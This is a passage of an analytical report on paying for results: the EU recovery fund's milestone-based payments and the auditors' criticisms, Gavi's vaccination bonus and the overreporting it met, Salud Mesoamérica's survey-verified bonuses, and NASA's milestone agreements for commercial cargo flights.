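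The Commission can correct such results by raising the amount for particularly important investments and reforms, or lowering it for minor reforms. The method doesn't specify by how much, so a government can only estimate what a missed milestone or target would cost it.

The Commission can't normally withhold more than the instalment a missed milestone or target belongs to. If the missed law in the table belonged to an instalment of €800 million, the country would lose €800 million instead of €1,143 million. Milestones that require a country to have proper audits and controls are an exception. Missing one of these blocks the full instalment and every later one, because without controls the Commission has little reason to trust the rest of the country's evidence.

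### The last round

Governments had until 31 August 2026 to finish the work and until 30 September to request payment, and the Commission has until 31 December to pay. According to The Brussels Times (2026), the Commission had paid €440 billion by the first deadline and could still pay up to €133 billion, almost a quarter of the total, in the remaining four months.

Some countries had also left much of the work until the end. By January, Italy had received 79% of its money but had met only 64% of its conditions. Its final request covered almost three times as many conditions as its average request, for about one and a half times as much money.

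By 7 October the Commission had paid €450 billion and was assessing 32 requests worth €123 billion. It planned to finish its preliminary assessments by 20 November, and told governments that it would not pause an assessment to wait for missing documents if that put the date at risk. The schedule left it little time to examine a lot of evidence. It had asked governments to send documents informally as soon as they had them, which would have spread the work out.

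The August deadline also ended governments' second chance to meet a missed condition. Nothing a government does after that date counts, so the Commission now reduces the payment immediately instead of first suspending the money for six months. A country that opened a bridge in September loses the money for it, even if the bridge is in use during the assessment.

Croatia applied for €2.67 billion two days before the deadline. In November the Commission found that it had met 44 of 46 milestones and 106 of 107 targets, The Brussels Times (2026) reported. The two missed milestones concerned a driverless taxi service, and the missed target was for building and rebuilding primary school classrooms. Croatia had partly met all three. Under the published method, it should lose money for the classrooms in proportion to the shortfall. The deduction for the taxi milestones is harder to calculate, because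 the Commission first has to judge what share of a new transport service exists.

Poland requested €12.7 billion and met 76 of 77 conditions, according to The Brussels Times (2026). It fell short on a target for upgrading and extending the ports that serve offshore wind farms. The Commission did not announce how much it would deduct in either case.

Ireland had met all 19 conditions for its final request, which was for only €225 million. The Commission still decided to start reducing the payment because Ireland had partly reversed three earlier milestones on annual carbon tax increases (The Brussels Times, 2026). The Commission had accepted those milestones in Ireland's first and third requests.

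Under the Facility's rules, a country can pass a new assessment only if it hasn't reversed milestones and targets that it passed before. If it has, the Commission uses the same pricing method to calculate a deduction that puts the EU budget where it would have been if the country had never passed the reversed milestone. The Commission takes this amount from the next payment, and in the final round it can take up to the whole payment. The IMF has no such rule for reversals.

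Ireland can also still correct its failure, which Croatia and Poland can't. When a government has reversed a measure, the Commission counts anything it does up to the date of the payment decision, so Ireland could restore the tax increases and keep the money. Croatia can't earn anything by building the missing classrooms now. All three governments have two months to contest the findings, a period that runs into January 2027. The Commission says it will use a legal exception to pay any amount it then concedes.

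Meanwhile, the EU is paying for the conditions that countries did meet. On 2 December it sent Germany its final €6 billion, bringing the country's total to €30.3 billion (The Brussels Times, *Germany secures final €6b in EU recovery funding as 36,000 buildings upgraded*). On the same day it sent Czechia its last €951 million, bringing the country to 99.4% of its allocation (The Brussels Times, *Czechia secures final €951m under EU recovery scheme, nearing full allocation*).

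### Conditions that changed before they fell due

Croatia met 98% of the conditions in its final request, and Poland met 99% of those in its own. Such figures are weak evidence that governments did what they originally promised, because they had rewritten many of the conditions by then.

A government can ask to amend its plan if objective circumstances have made a milestone or target unachievable. The European Commission also accepts a "better alternative" that preserves the plan's overall ambition. In its June 2025 communication *NextGenerationEU*, the Commission urged governments to revise their plans in time for the deadline. Its suggestions included dropping intermediate milestones and minor reforms, removing measures that were no longer feasible, and putting capital into national promotional banks, which lend for public purposes.

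Governments took the advice, and between then and the end of January 2026, 24 of them amended 2,344 measures according to the main text of De Lemos and colleagues' analysis, or 2,496 according to its chart notes. Either figure exceeds the total for all the Facility's earlier years. Spain amended 162 measures in one revision, and Italy changed 174 in one of its own, including ten removed and ten added.

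The stated reasons for the changes also shifted. Before June 2025, governments justified 46% of the changes by saying that a measure was wholly or partly unachievable, and 15% by saying that the change would reduce administrative burdens. Afterwards, those shares were 22% and 57%. Most of the Council's decisions don't explain how a change reduced the burden for a particular project, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a government dropped unnecessary paperwork or a requirement it was about to miss.

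An IMF waiver leaves a record that the borrower missed its target, whereas a country that amends its recovery plan can pass with no miss on record. In April 2025 Bulgaria, with the Commission's agreement, withdrew its second payment request, which was already under assessment. It revised its plan and resubmitted the request in July. It still failed the anti-corruption milestone, so an amendment doesn't guarantee a pass.

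Some of the changes were surely reasonable, since governments wrote their first plans before energy and building costs soared. The European Parliament proposed instead to give well-advanced projects 18 more months to meet the same conditions. The Commission did not propose the legal change this required, and argued that governments already had enough flexibility to amend their plans.

De Lemos and colleagues also cite a study by Miró and Fernández-Pasarín of the revisions made between 2021 and 2024, which found that the Commission and Council had approved some that arose from domestic politics. They describe the plans as "negotiated and negotiable contracts". The revisions in the study came before the much larger wave that followed the June communication.

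Eight countries also reduced the loans they could draw, which cut the Facility from €651 billion to €577 billion. The smaller total alone raised the share already paid from 60.5% to 68.3%, so this percentage is a poor guide to progress. Spain's share rose from 44% to 70% because it gave up about €60 billion in loans. Delay was not its only reason, since it could by then borrow on the market almost as cheaply.

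### What the auditors object to

The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's budget, has criticised this way of paying since before the Facility began. Its report *RRF traceability and transparency* (2026) repeated earlier findings that milestones and targets vary in ambition, are sometimes unclear and don't always show that a government has completed a measure. A vague milestone makes a false pass more likely and harder to prove, because nobody can establish what the country had to do.

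The auditors also object that the conditions mostly measure outputs rather than results, such as better job prospects for people who took a course. Germany's last payment covered the renovation of more than 36,000 buildings, and Poland's final request included 1,486 low- and zero-emission buses. These figures count the buildings and buses, but they don't measure how much energy the renovations save or how many people ride the buses.

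The Commission defends the method as a whole. Dell'Omodarme (2026), in *Recovery*, quotes a statement that the method "has proven effective" in directing money towards concrete results and allows rigorous checks before payment. The Court's president, Tony Murphy, told members of the European Parliament that the Court did not consider the Facility performance-based at all. They disagree partly about what counts as a result, since the Commission includes a finished building. The Commission also has a practical point, because lower energy bills and better jobs can take years to appear. Some health donors pay for outcomes that they measure with surveys, but they don't have to judge thousands of different measures by one deadline.

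#### Fraud

Paying for finished work can make it harder to recover money lost to fraud. Suppose a builder bribes an official to win a school contract at an inflated price, and then builds the school. If the milestone was a finished school, the country has met it. Under a scheme that reimburses costs, the Commission could refuse to cover the inflated price. Under the recovery fund, it maintains that it has no legal basis for recovering the money, because the school it paid for was built.

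The European Court of Auditors' *Tackling fraud in the RRF* (2026) concluded that the requirements for national anti-fraud systems lacked precision and that nobody could accurately estimate how much fraud there was. The Brussels Times' *EU auditors raise fraud concerns over EU's €650m Covid recovery fund* (2026; the figure should be €650bn) reports more of the auditors' findings. The Commission finished checking ten countries' anti-fraud systems only after making the first round of payments. About 65% of the national bodies that carried out or audited the measures used Arachne, the Commission's data-mining tool for spotting suspicious projects. The auditors found no case of a whistleblower reporting fraud involving the Facility.

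At the end of 2024, the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates crimes against the EU budget, was investigating 307 cases connected with the Facility, with estimated damage of €2.8 billion. Courts may not confirm all of them. Italy accounted for the vast majority of the cases and was also the only country to make full use of Arachne. It may have so many cases because it looks for fraud more thoroughly, although the auditors say the cases were linked to one another and centred on a single action.

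In reply, the Commission said that member states are primarily responsible for preventing fraud and recovering money, and that the four national systems the auditors studied in detail were generally adequate. It accepted the auditors' recommendations to improve the reporting of suspected fraud and to issue guidance on recoveries. But it held that fraud in a project can't harm the EU's finances if the government never puts that project forward as evidence for a milestone. The auditors want governments to report those cases too. A government that recovers stolen money doesn't have to return it to the EU budget.

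#### Tracing the money

The auditors asked ten countries who had received the money and what the work had cost. Six systematically collected all of this information, the Netherlands and Spain collected everything except actual costs, and France and Germany gathered it only on request. France couldn't name the final recipients for three of the five measures the auditors sampled, and took more than six months to supply the costs.

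Every country publishes a list of its 100 largest recipients, but public bodies account for more than 80% of the money on these lists. A ministry that pays a construction company appears as the recipient, and the list does not show the company's share. Of the ten countries, only Bulgaria publishes the amounts that contractors receive.

The auditors suspect that the cost estimates used to set the payments were sometimes too high. They looked at 19 finished measures in Austria, Latvia, Malta and Romania and found that 15 had cost less than planned. Together, the 19 cost about €682 million, 8% less than the estimated €745 million. This is weak evidence of overpayment across the whole Facility, because one Austrian remedial teaching programme accounts for most of the difference and some unfinished measures in three of the four countries were over budget.

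Paying for results gives a country a reason to work efficiently, because it keeps what it saves. But a funder that never learns the actual costs can't tell whether the country was efficient or its estimate was inflated, and will lack the same information when it sets its next prices. The Commission says the law gives it no basis for requesting the actual costs of each measure, while the auditors consider the law unclear. The Commission attributes the differences in data collection to differences between national administrations, and points to the assessments and progress reports it already publishes.

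The simplification is also only partial. All ten governments generally reimburse final recipients for their actual costs, so a company or town council still has to keep its invoices.

### After the last payment

The Commission can penalise a government for reversing a reform only until the final payment. From January 2027, a government could repeal a reform that the Facility paid for without losing any of the money. The Commission will keep monitoring economic policy through the European Semester, the EU's annual round of reviews and recommendations, but neither the auditors nor De Lemos and colleagues consider the available tools an adequate remedy.

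While the payments lasted, they helped keep some reforms in place. De Lemos and colleagues summarise case studies by Bokhorst and Capati of three countries where new governments came to power. The Facility did most to preserve existing policy in Italy, where a lot of money was at stake. It had a moderate effect in Slovakia and less in the Netherlands, where politicians largely treated it as a nuisance. This pressure also limits what voters can change at an election, because a new government must honour its predecessor's plan or risk losing the money.

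For the 2028–2034 budget, the Commission has proposed extending the method well beyond a temporary recovery fund. Each country would have a single National and Regional Partnership Plan, covering areas such as farming, regional development and migration, and would again be paid for meeting milestones and targets. Financing not linked to costs would become a standard method. The proposal, as De Lemos and colleagues described it in February 2026, addresses reversals with checks for at least five years after each payment. It would also require more detailed data on recipients, contractors and subcontractors.

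The auditors ask for clearer objectives and a stronger system for checking that spending complies with the law. They also want the EU to publish the amounts paid to everyone who receives its money, including contractors, and to require governments to report actual costs in any similar future scheme. The Commission refused to reopen the EU's general financial rules, saying they had been agreed only 18 months earlier after long negotiations. It left the question of cost reporting to the Council and Parliament. Under the Commission's proposal, its own auditors would not be expected to verify what the work had cost, and Parliament would have to approve the accounts for hundreds of billions of euros without that information.

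## Health aid paid on measured results

It's much harder for a government to prove how many children it has vaccinated than to prove that it has passed a law, because the national vaccination figure starts as tally marks in clinics all over the country. Two health programmes have paid for results of this kind, and they differed mainly in who measured them. Gavi, an alliance of governments, UN agencies, foundations and vaccine makers that helps poor countries immunise children, based its payments on the countries' own figures. Salud Mesoamérica, a programme for the poorest people in Central America and southern Mexico, relied on surveys by outsiders.

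### Gavi's $20 bonus

Gavi's Immunisation Services Support scheme began in 2000. A country received investment money for two years. From the third year, it could earn $20 for every infant, above a baseline number, who had received all three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Governments chose how to spend the money. Harris's article *Protecting children from harm*, which presents Gavi's work, describes a Tanzanian district that used $13,000 to discuss immunisation with local people, train health workers, repair vaccine refrigerators and buy bicycles for deliveries.

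Clinic staff counted the doses, district officers added up the clinics' reports, and the national office added up the districts' totals. Gavi later explained that its board chose these figures because it needed timely data and wanted to strengthen governments' own record-keeping instead of creating a parallel system.

A country also had to pass an audit before it could collect the bonus. Bosch-Capblanch, Ronveaux and colleagues, in *The accuracy and quality of immunisation information systems*, report on 47 of these audits, in 41 countries, between 2002 and 2005. Gavi hired independent companies, which sent two consultants to each country for two weeks. Together with two members of the national programme's staff, they visited four randomly chosen districts and six clinics in each. They recounted the doses in the clinics' own records and compared the total with what the clinics had reported:

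verification factor = doses recounted in clinic records ÷ doses reported

The auditors weighted the results to get a national figure, and the pass mark was 80%. A country that had reported 1,000 doses but could show records for only 780 would fail. Of the 41 countries, 21 failed. They had to draw up a plan for better reporting, and Gavi encouraged them to try again two years later. Six did, and all six passed.

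Gavi had an outside verifier and was willing to withhold money, but the auditors were comparing one set of papers with another. Ronveaux, Rickert and colleagues acknowledge in *The immunization data quality audit* that the auditors could miss a dose that a nurse had recorded but never given. The auditors also left out districts they couldn't reach, including 55% of those in Yemen. A low score didn't prove fraud. In an earlier group of 557 clinics, 40% had reported more doses than the auditors could verify, but many of these clinics had not kept their tally sheets.

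### What household surveys showed

Lim, Stein and colleagues (2008), in *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives*, checked the official figures against household surveys, in which interviewers ask mothers or other carers which vaccines a child has had. They estimated coverage in 193 countries from 1986 to 2006, using a regression to fill in the years between surveys and some administrative data to supplement them. Then they tested whether the gap between official and survey figures was larger when Gavi's scheme was running. In simplified form, their model was:

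official coverage − survey coverage = country effect + year effect + b × (1 if the scheme was running, 0 if not) + error

The country effect controls for anything permanent about a country, such as a habit of exaggerating, and the year effect controls for worldwide trends. The coefficient b, the change in the gap associated with the bonus, was positive and statistically significant. The model can't separate the bonus's effect from that of anything else that changed in these countries when they joined the scheme, but the timing suggests the bonus may have widened the gap.

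| 51 countries in Gavi's scheme, up to 2006 | Official figures | Surveys (95% uncertainty interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Additional children vaccinated | 13.9 million | 7.4 million (5.7–9.2 million) |
| Gavi's payments | $290 million paid | $150 million justified ($115–184 million) |

If the surveys were right, Gavi paid about $39 for each additional child instead of $20. According to the University of Washington's *Global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008), six countries reported about four times the increase that the surveys found, while eight reported less than the surveys found. Niger and Mali had coverage of almost 100% in official figures but closer to 50% in surveys. Guinea had one of the widest gaps, even though it had scored 95% in its second audit. The gap and the audit score may concern different years, but they are also what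 one would expect if clinics kept consistent records of doses they hadn't given.

Lim said that nobody knew exactly why the gaps were so large, but suggested poor record-keeping and pressure on health workers to meet their supervisors' targets as possible causes. The study also found large gaps during an earlier international vaccination campaign that set targets, long before Gavi offered its bonus. Immunisation data are often poor in any case. *Data quality of reported child immunization coverage in 194 countries* found anomalies, including missing figures, in 47% of the data points that countries should have reported between 2000 and 2019.

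Surveys also have errors, and they mostly undercount vaccinations. The Center for Global Development's *New Lancet Article about GAVI Shows Need for Improved Monitoring* (2008) points out that mothers forget doses, while health workers may tick a box without giving the injection or vaccinate the same child more than once. The true figure probably lies between the surveys and the health workers' records.

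### Gavi's reply

Gavi froze its reward payments within days of the study's publication, as Development Today's *GAVI halts reward payments. Study reveals bogus vaccine reporting* (2008) reported. Gavi stressed that the study had found no misuse of funds and invited Christopher Murray, one of the study's authors, to join a task team on its data. The freeze also affected countries that had reported accurately or underreported.

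Gavi reviewed the 51 countries one by one and estimated that it may have overpaid eight of them by a total of $30–40 million. Its *Immunisation services support ISS update* objects that Lim and colleagues counted two countries that had never received a reward, and mixed investment money with reward payments. The second objection has some support, since 13.9 million children at $20 each would have earned $278 million, not $290 million.

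Gavi's other arguments are weaker. It said the study ignored uncertainty in its statistical models, but even the top of the published range, $184 million, is $106 million below what Gavi paid. Gavi based its own estimate on coverage figures from the World Health Organization and UNICEF, which draw partly on the countries' reports and which Lim and colleagues had also found too high. The two analyses can therefore establish only that somewhere between 10% and 48% of the money was an overpayment.

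### What replaced the bonus

Gavi's board decided in 2011 to merge the bonus into its wider grants for health systems, with part of each grant fixed and part dependent on performance. According to Harris, the terms varied with a country's starting coverage.

| Starting coverage | Fixed share of the possible total | How the country earns more |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 20% | 40% for maintaining or raising coverage, and 40% if nine in ten districts reach 80% |
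| 70% to 90% | 40% | $20 per additional child with three doses, and $20 per additional child vaccinated against measles |
| Below 70% | 60% | The same two payments |

The larger fixed shares reduce what a government can gain by exaggerating. The new measures also address a fault in the old bonus, which covered only one vaccine and paid the same for every child. A government could earn more by vaccinating children near a town than by sending a team to a remote valley, and it earned nothing for vaccinating children against measles. Bosch-Capblanch and colleagues had asked whether such a scheme would lead governments to neglect inequality within their countries, but thought the answer was not straightforward. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of unmeasured tasks suggests that governments would neglect it.

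The district payment depends on figures from the level where the auditors had found most of the errors. In Ronveaux and colleagues' audits, 18 countries reported coverage above 100% in some districts. The board's minutes, as summarised by Gavi (2012), record concern about "the possibility of manipulation of data" and mention biomarkers, biological signs of vaccination, as a possible check. Gavi kept national figures as its first choice, compared them with the WHO and UNICEF estimates, and used independent surveys where reliable data were especially hard to get.

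Between 2011 and 2015, official figures for immunisation coverage still differed from survey estimates by more than 10% in 32 of the 73 countries eligible for Gavi's support, according to *Root Causes of Poor Immunisation Data Quality and Proven Interventions*. Gavi later required every applicant to have regular surveys and a plan for improving its data.

### Salud Mesoamérica

Salud Mesoamérica operated in seven Central American countries and the Mexican state of Chiapas. The Gates Foundation, the Carlos Slim Foundation and Spain's aid agency funded it, and the Inter-American Development Bank ran it. Its aims included cutting infant mortality by 15% among the poorest fifth of the region's people, according to *Healthy competition drives success in results-based aid*.

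Donors and the government split the cost of each project equally. According to *In-kind incentives and health worker performance*, a study of El Salvador, a country that met 80% of its targets after 24 months earned a bonus equal to 25% of the total funding. The government could spend the bonus on anything in the health sector. A country that fell short got no bonus but kept the grant. On a $20 million project, each side would put in $10 million, and a successful government would get $5 million, half of its own contribution.

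*Institutional Delivery and Satisfaction among Indigenous and Poor Women* explains that researchers surveyed households in the poorest fifth of municipalities in each country. They chose localities at random, giving larger ones a greater chance of selection, and counted every household in each, typically about 150. They then interviewed 30 households that included a woman of childbearing age or a child under five. They also surveyed a sample of public clinics. Because the surveys covered only poor municipalities, a government couldn't pass by improving services for the better off.

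The institute that had challenged Gavi's figures was closely involved. Many of its staff, along with people from the Inter-American Development Bank, co-wrote *Salud Mesoamérica 2015 Initiative* (Mokdad, Colson and colleagues, 2015), which reported the design and first findings. The institute was independent of the governments it measured, but less so of the donors, since the Gates Foundation had helped to found it.

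*Supply-side interventions to improve health* reports the first results. Researchers surveyed 365 clinics at the start and 368 in the same areas 18 to 24 months later. El Salvador, Honduras, Nicaragua and Panama met their targets, while Guatemala, Belize and Chiapas missed theirs. All seven had made progress, so a lenient judge could have passed them all. Guatemala and Chiapas then carried out improvement plans, and a further survey nine to 12 months later showed they had reached the targets they missed. Like the EU's six-month suspension, this arrangement gave late recipients a reason to finish the work.

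These first targets concerned what clinics could provide, including drugs and services. Meeting them is good evidence that clinics became better equipped, but not that fewer infants died. Comparing the same areas before and after also doesn't show how much the bonus contributed, because the countries received grants and technical help too. Separating these effects would require a comparison group, which is why some funders ask for randomised trials before they expand a programme.

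Under the 80% rule, a country with ten targets can also give up on the two hardest and still collect the full bonus. A bonus paid to a ministry doesn't directly reward the people who treat patients. In October 2015, during the programme's second phase, El Salvador began offering health teams non-cash rewards.

The contract for a World Bank Program-for-Results loan, the type that Gelb and colleagues sorted by payment condition, names each payment indicator and how it will be verified. The verifier may be a private firm or a public body such as an audit office. But a clear contract doesn't make the figures accurate. Gavi's rules also specified the data source, and Gavi followed them, but the figures were still inaccurate.

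### Near the pass mark

An outside verifier has less reason to exaggerate but can still be wrong by chance, because it checks only a sample. Gavi's audits visited four districts per country, and Ronveaux and colleagues report an average margin of error of about 30 percentage points, which implies a standard error of roughly 9 points. A country with a true verification factor of 70% would then pass about one audit in seven, and a country at 90% would fail just as often. Kenya passed its second audit with 85%, but its confidence interval ran from 68% to 103%.

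Chance also makes second audits look better than they should. Some countries fail because the auditors happen to pick bad districts, and they tend to score higher next time even if nothing has changed. In five of the six countries that Gavi audited again after a failure, the confidence intervals from the two audits overlapped. But the clinics' record-keeping scores improved significantly in all six, so some of the progress was probably real.

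Household surveys can be much more precise, but they don't remove the problem. In an invented example, a country earns its bonus if 80% of children are vaccinated, and interviewers survey 900 children in 30 villages. Children in the same village tend to be alike, so assume the 900 provide as much information as 450 chosen independently. The standard error at the 80% pass mark is then √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 450), or 1.9 percentage points.

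| True coverage (invented example) | Chance of passing, 900 children | Chance of passing, 3,600 children in 120 villages |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 78% | 15% | 2% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 82% | 87% | 99% |
| 84% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

With a survey of 900 children, a country at 82% has a 13% chance of a false hold, and a country at 78% has a 15% chance of a false pass. If the funder instead accepts any survey result of 77% or more, the country at 82% will almost always pass, but the country at 78% will also pass about 70% of the time.

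Using several targets reduces the effect of survey error. Suppose a country must meet eight of ten targets, each with an 80% threshold and the same survey error. If the errors are independent, a country at 78% on every target will almost never pass, while one at 82% on every target will pass 86% of the time. In practice, the same households supply the data for several targets, so the errors are related and the protection is weaker.

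Paying per child avoids an abrupt cut-off, but it requires an accurate measure of change, which takes two surveys, each with its own errors. Suppose a country with a million infants raises coverage from 75% to 80%. At $20 for each additional child covered, it has earned $1 million. Two surveys of 900 children each could put the rise anywhere from zero to about 10 points, so the payment could range from nothing to $2.1 million. Gavi therefore couldn't have fixed its bonus just by replacing official figures with small surveys.

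### Paying for better evidence

Halving a survey's standard error takes four times as many interviews. Ronveaux and colleagues say that money and logistics determined the size of Gavi's audits, which covered as many places as two teams could visit in two weeks. Surveys also usually describe children born in earlier years, so by the time a government learns of a problem from one, it will have missed another group of infants.

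Poor evidence also costs money. Lim and colleagues estimated that Gavi overpaid by an average of $2.7 million per country. Gavi estimated that it overpaid eight countries by about $4–5 million each. A survey that cost less than the overpayment it prevented would have paid for itself, but surveying a country that had reported accurately would have saved nothing.

A funder doesn't need to survey every country every year if governments can't predict when it will. The Center for Global Development suggested that Gavi consider penalties for persistent gaming. If the penalties outweighed the gain from exaggerating, a few surprise surveys could improve reporting everywhere. But the surveys would have to be precise enough to distinguish exaggeration from sampling error, or the funder would punish honest governments.

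## Milestone payments to companies: NASA cargo flights, Intel's chip subsidy and investment in OpenAI

A funder that pays companies can often use evidence that is easier to check than a vaccination rate, such as an engine firing on a test stand or a bank's confirmation that investors' money has arrived. In 2006 NASA began paying companies on both kinds of evidence to develop spacecraft that could carry cargo to the International Space Station.

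NASA planned to retire the Space Shuttle in 2010, and its foreign partners' vehicles couldn't carry enough to replace it. According to *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services*, NASA's official history of the programme (Hackler, 2014), the agency's head set aside a fixed $500 million to help private companies fill the gap. The companies would design and own the spacecraft, invest their own money and look for other customers. Once they had shown that the vehicles worked, NASA would buy flights under separate contracts.

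### A price for each milestone

Under a traditional cost-plus contract, NASA covers a company's costs and adds a fee, so it also pays for overruns. In the cargo programme, NASA paid a fixed sum for each milestone only after the company had completed it. The first two agreements, signed in August 2006, were worth up to $278 million for SpaceX, then four years old, and $207 million for Rocketplane Kistler.

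NASA also gave up its usual right to end an agreement at will, because that right would have deterred the private investors it wanted to attract. It could end an agreement only if the company consented, if the company failed to perform, or for reasons beyond NASA's control, such as Congress refusing the money, so a missed milestone was its main ground for doing so.

The companies proposed their own milestones and NASA negotiated them. GAO's *NASA* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, gives the prices in SpaceX's agreement. They include:

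| SpaceX milestone | Due | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the project management plan | September 2006 | $23.1 million |
| First round of private financing | March 2007 | $10 million |
| Review of requirements for the second demonstration flight | March 2007 | $31.1 million |
| Critical design review for the first demonstration flight | August 2007 | $8.1 million |
| First firing of the Draco thruster | March 2008 | $6 million |

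The first eight milestones were all plans, reviews or financing, and paid $138.8 million in total, half the value of the agreement. By June 2009 SpaceX had collected $234 million, or 84%, but had not yet flown the Falcon 9 rocket it was building. The early payments gave a young company working capital, which the charities in the WASH programme had to find elsewhere. But they left NASA only $44 million to withhold over the demonstration flights, which were the main purpose of the agreement. By then SpaceX had a stronger reason to finish, because in December 2008 NASA had awarded it a $1.6 billion contract for 12 cargo deliveries.

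GAO found that SpaceX had completed its first 14 milestones on time. This record is slightly less impressive because NASA and SpaceX had rescheduled some milestones in February 2008.

### Who certified the work

NASA checked whether the companies had met their milestones. It gave each company a project executive, who could call on engineers from across the agency, eventually more than 100. For a major design review, these specialists usually had two or three weeks to read the company's documents and write down their concerns, sometimes as many as 600. NASA's support contractor merged duplicates and removed anything outside the programme's scope, and the project executive decided which of the rest the company had to answer. The company chaired the final meeting, but NASA decided whether it had passed. After approval, the money could reach the company's account within three days.

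The same engineers also advised the companies. Hans Koenigsmann, a SpaceX vice president, said of the relationship, "If we fail, they fail." A verifier in that position has some reason to be lenient, especially in a design review, which relies heavily on judgement. It has less room to be lenient when a spacecraft has to reach the station. NASA also gathered its own evidence from the test flights, using radar and tracking cameras left over from the Shuttle programme.

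Even a physical milestone could be hard to judge. One of the later agreements, with Orbital Sciences, included a payment for completing the first stage of its rocket. Orbital then changed the order of construction and attached parts of the second stage before the first was finished. Read literally, the milestone would have required Orbital to remove those parts, finish the first stage and put them back. NASA instead inspected the partly built rocket, checked the paperwork for the missing pieces and accepted the milestone. The decision was sensible, but it required a verifier who knew enough about rockets to judge whether the change was harmless or just an excuse.

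### Rocketplane Kistler

NASA received 21 proposals in 2006. SpaceX was the clear first choice, but the selection council split evenly between SpaceDev and Rocketplane Kistler for the second company. SpaceDev had better finances but a riskier design than Rocketplane Kistler, which had very little money but was well advanced in developing a reusable rocket, the K-1. The firm that began the K-1 had gone bankrupt in 2003 with debts of more than $600 million.

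Scott Horowitz, the NASA official who made the decision, chose Rocketplane Kistler partly because its agreement would include financing milestones. If the company failed to attract investors, NASA could stop before it had spent much. This option to stop helped a risky project begin, as the theory of staging predicts.

The company passed its first two technical milestones on schedule. Its first financing round, for $40 million, took an extra month. FlightGlobal reported that the company had planned to raise $416 million in three rounds by February 2008. Its investment bank then advised it to raise everything at once. In February 2007, NASA agreed to combine the second and third rounds into one milestone of $500 million, due that May.

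Rocketplane Kistler missed the deadline, and NASA extended it to July. By then the company had found $300 million, including more than $200 million that a Canadian pension fund was willing to invest. It had also missed a technical milestone, the critical design review of its cargo module, because it was short of money. NASA gave 30 days' notice in September and ended the agreement on 18 October 2007, having paid the company $32.1 million.

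The February amendment probably hurt the company. Under the original schedule, $300 million would have covered the first two rounds, though late, and left $116 million to raise by February 2008. Under the new schedule, raising only $300 million counted as a failure. The original schedule might not have saved the company, however. The pension fund might have waited for others to commit the rest before investing, and by that summer the American mortgage crisis was making investors nervous.

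The company blamed NASA for some of its trouble. Investors wanted to know whether NASA would buy flights on the K-1, and NASA wouldn't promise to. In April 2007, while the company was looking for money in New York, NASA announced a $719 million extension of its contract with Russia for crew and cargo flights. It later indicated that it might buy only three flights from American companies, far fewer than it eventually did. So the trigger depended partly on NASA's behaviour, unlike a rocket test.

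Still, this was not a false hold, because the company didn't have the $500 million that the condition required. A financing milestone can't show whether the company could have built a working rocket with the money. Its parent company's later bankruptcy doesn't show this either, because losing NASA's support can't have helped.

### Why NASA could stop

The company was $200 million short of its fundraising target, which left no room for a panel of engineers to judge the milestone substantially met. NASA had also spent only about 16% of the award, so it had no large investment to rescue.

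More important, NASA had other suppliers. SpaceX was still at work, and the Shuttle was still flying. NASA had also signed unpaid agreements with five companies that had lost the first competition, giving them technical advice in return for progress reports. These agreements required little more than staff time from NASA. When Rocketplane Kistler's money became available, 13 companies applied, including four of those five.

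The official in charge could spend the money on someone else, an option Svensson wanted aid donors to have. Satellite Today (2007) reported that NASA put $174.7 million into the new competition. After deducting the cost of running the programme, NASA awarded $170 million to Orbital Sciences in February 2008, four months after the termination.

A legal challenge by Rocketplane Kistler delayed the new award. The company argued that NASA was really buying research for itself and should have used an ordinary procurement contract. According to SpaceNews, Congress barred a new award until GAO, which rules on such disputes, had decided the case. GAO rejected the challenge in January.

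Orbital was a safer choice. It had been in business for more than 25 years and could pay its share from its own funds, so its agreement contained no financing milestones. Bruce Manners, NASA's project executive for both companies, said the agency had "gotten our hands burnt" on business risk and wanted less of it the second time.

### When NASA needed its suppliers

By 2009 NASA was in a weaker position because it planned to rely on SpaceX and Orbital for 14 of the last 19 cargo missions to the station through 2015. GAO reported that if the companies' vehicles weren't ready in 2011, NASA could no longer keep six astronauts on board. The Japanese and European agencies had no plans to build extra cargo craft, and a new order of Russian ones would take at least two years.

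SpaceX reached the station in May 2012, about two and a half years behind its original schedule, and Orbital in September 2013, almost three years behind. NASA could not terminate an agreement for delay alone as long as it judged that the company was making reasonable progress. Meanwhile, Congress approved another $300 million for the programme, and NASA added $118 million to each company's agreement.

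| Company | Original award | Added in 2011 | NASA's total payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $278 million | $118 million | $396 million |
| Orbital Sciences | $170 million | $118 million | $288 million |
| Rocketplane Kistler | $207 million | None | $32.1 million |

Hackler describes the suppliers as having become "too important to fail", which sounds much like the soft budget constraint discussed in connection with the IMF. But NASA tied the new money to new milestones, mostly extra tests, and didn't waive the missed flights or pay for them early. Orbital used some of its share for a trial launch of its rocket before the mission to the station. It had wanted one from the start, but there had been no money for it. Even so, a company that is late doesn't usually expect a larger budget, and NASA probably wouldn't have offered one to Rocketplane Kistler in 2007.

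NASA kept the decision to let a spacecraft approach the station separate from the payments. However many milestones a company had passed, it first had to satisfy the station's safety reviewers and then show in orbit that its spacecraft could manoeuvre and retreat on command. During SpaceX's 2012 flight, two sensors on its Dragon spacecraft began to give conflicting readings shortly before the final approach. SpaceX pulled the spacecraft back, changed the software and tried again before NASA gave the station's crew permission to capture it. In 2013 a mismatch in navigation software delayed the arrival of Orbital's spacecraft by a week. Orbital stood to receive a payment at the end of that flight, but the astronauts' safety didn't depend on Orbital's willingness to risk that payment.

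### What the Falcon 9 comparison shows

NASA used its cost model to estimate that developing Falcon 9 in the agency's usual way would have cost between $443 million and about $4 billion. According to Hackler, the actual cost was about $400 million, or about a tenth of the highest estimate.

The "up to" figure in that comparison is based on the high estimate. Against the low estimate, the saving is only about 10%. Both estimates are for a rocket that NASA never built, and the wide range between them suggests that the saving depends heavily on assumptions about how NASA would have built it.

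The $400 million, which is the cost of the rocket regardless of who paid, is also easy to confuse with the $396 million NASA paid SpaceX toward both the rocket and the Dragon spacecraft. SpaceX added about $454 million to NASA's contribution. Orbital spent about $590 million of its own money and received $425 million from government sources, including money for its launch site.

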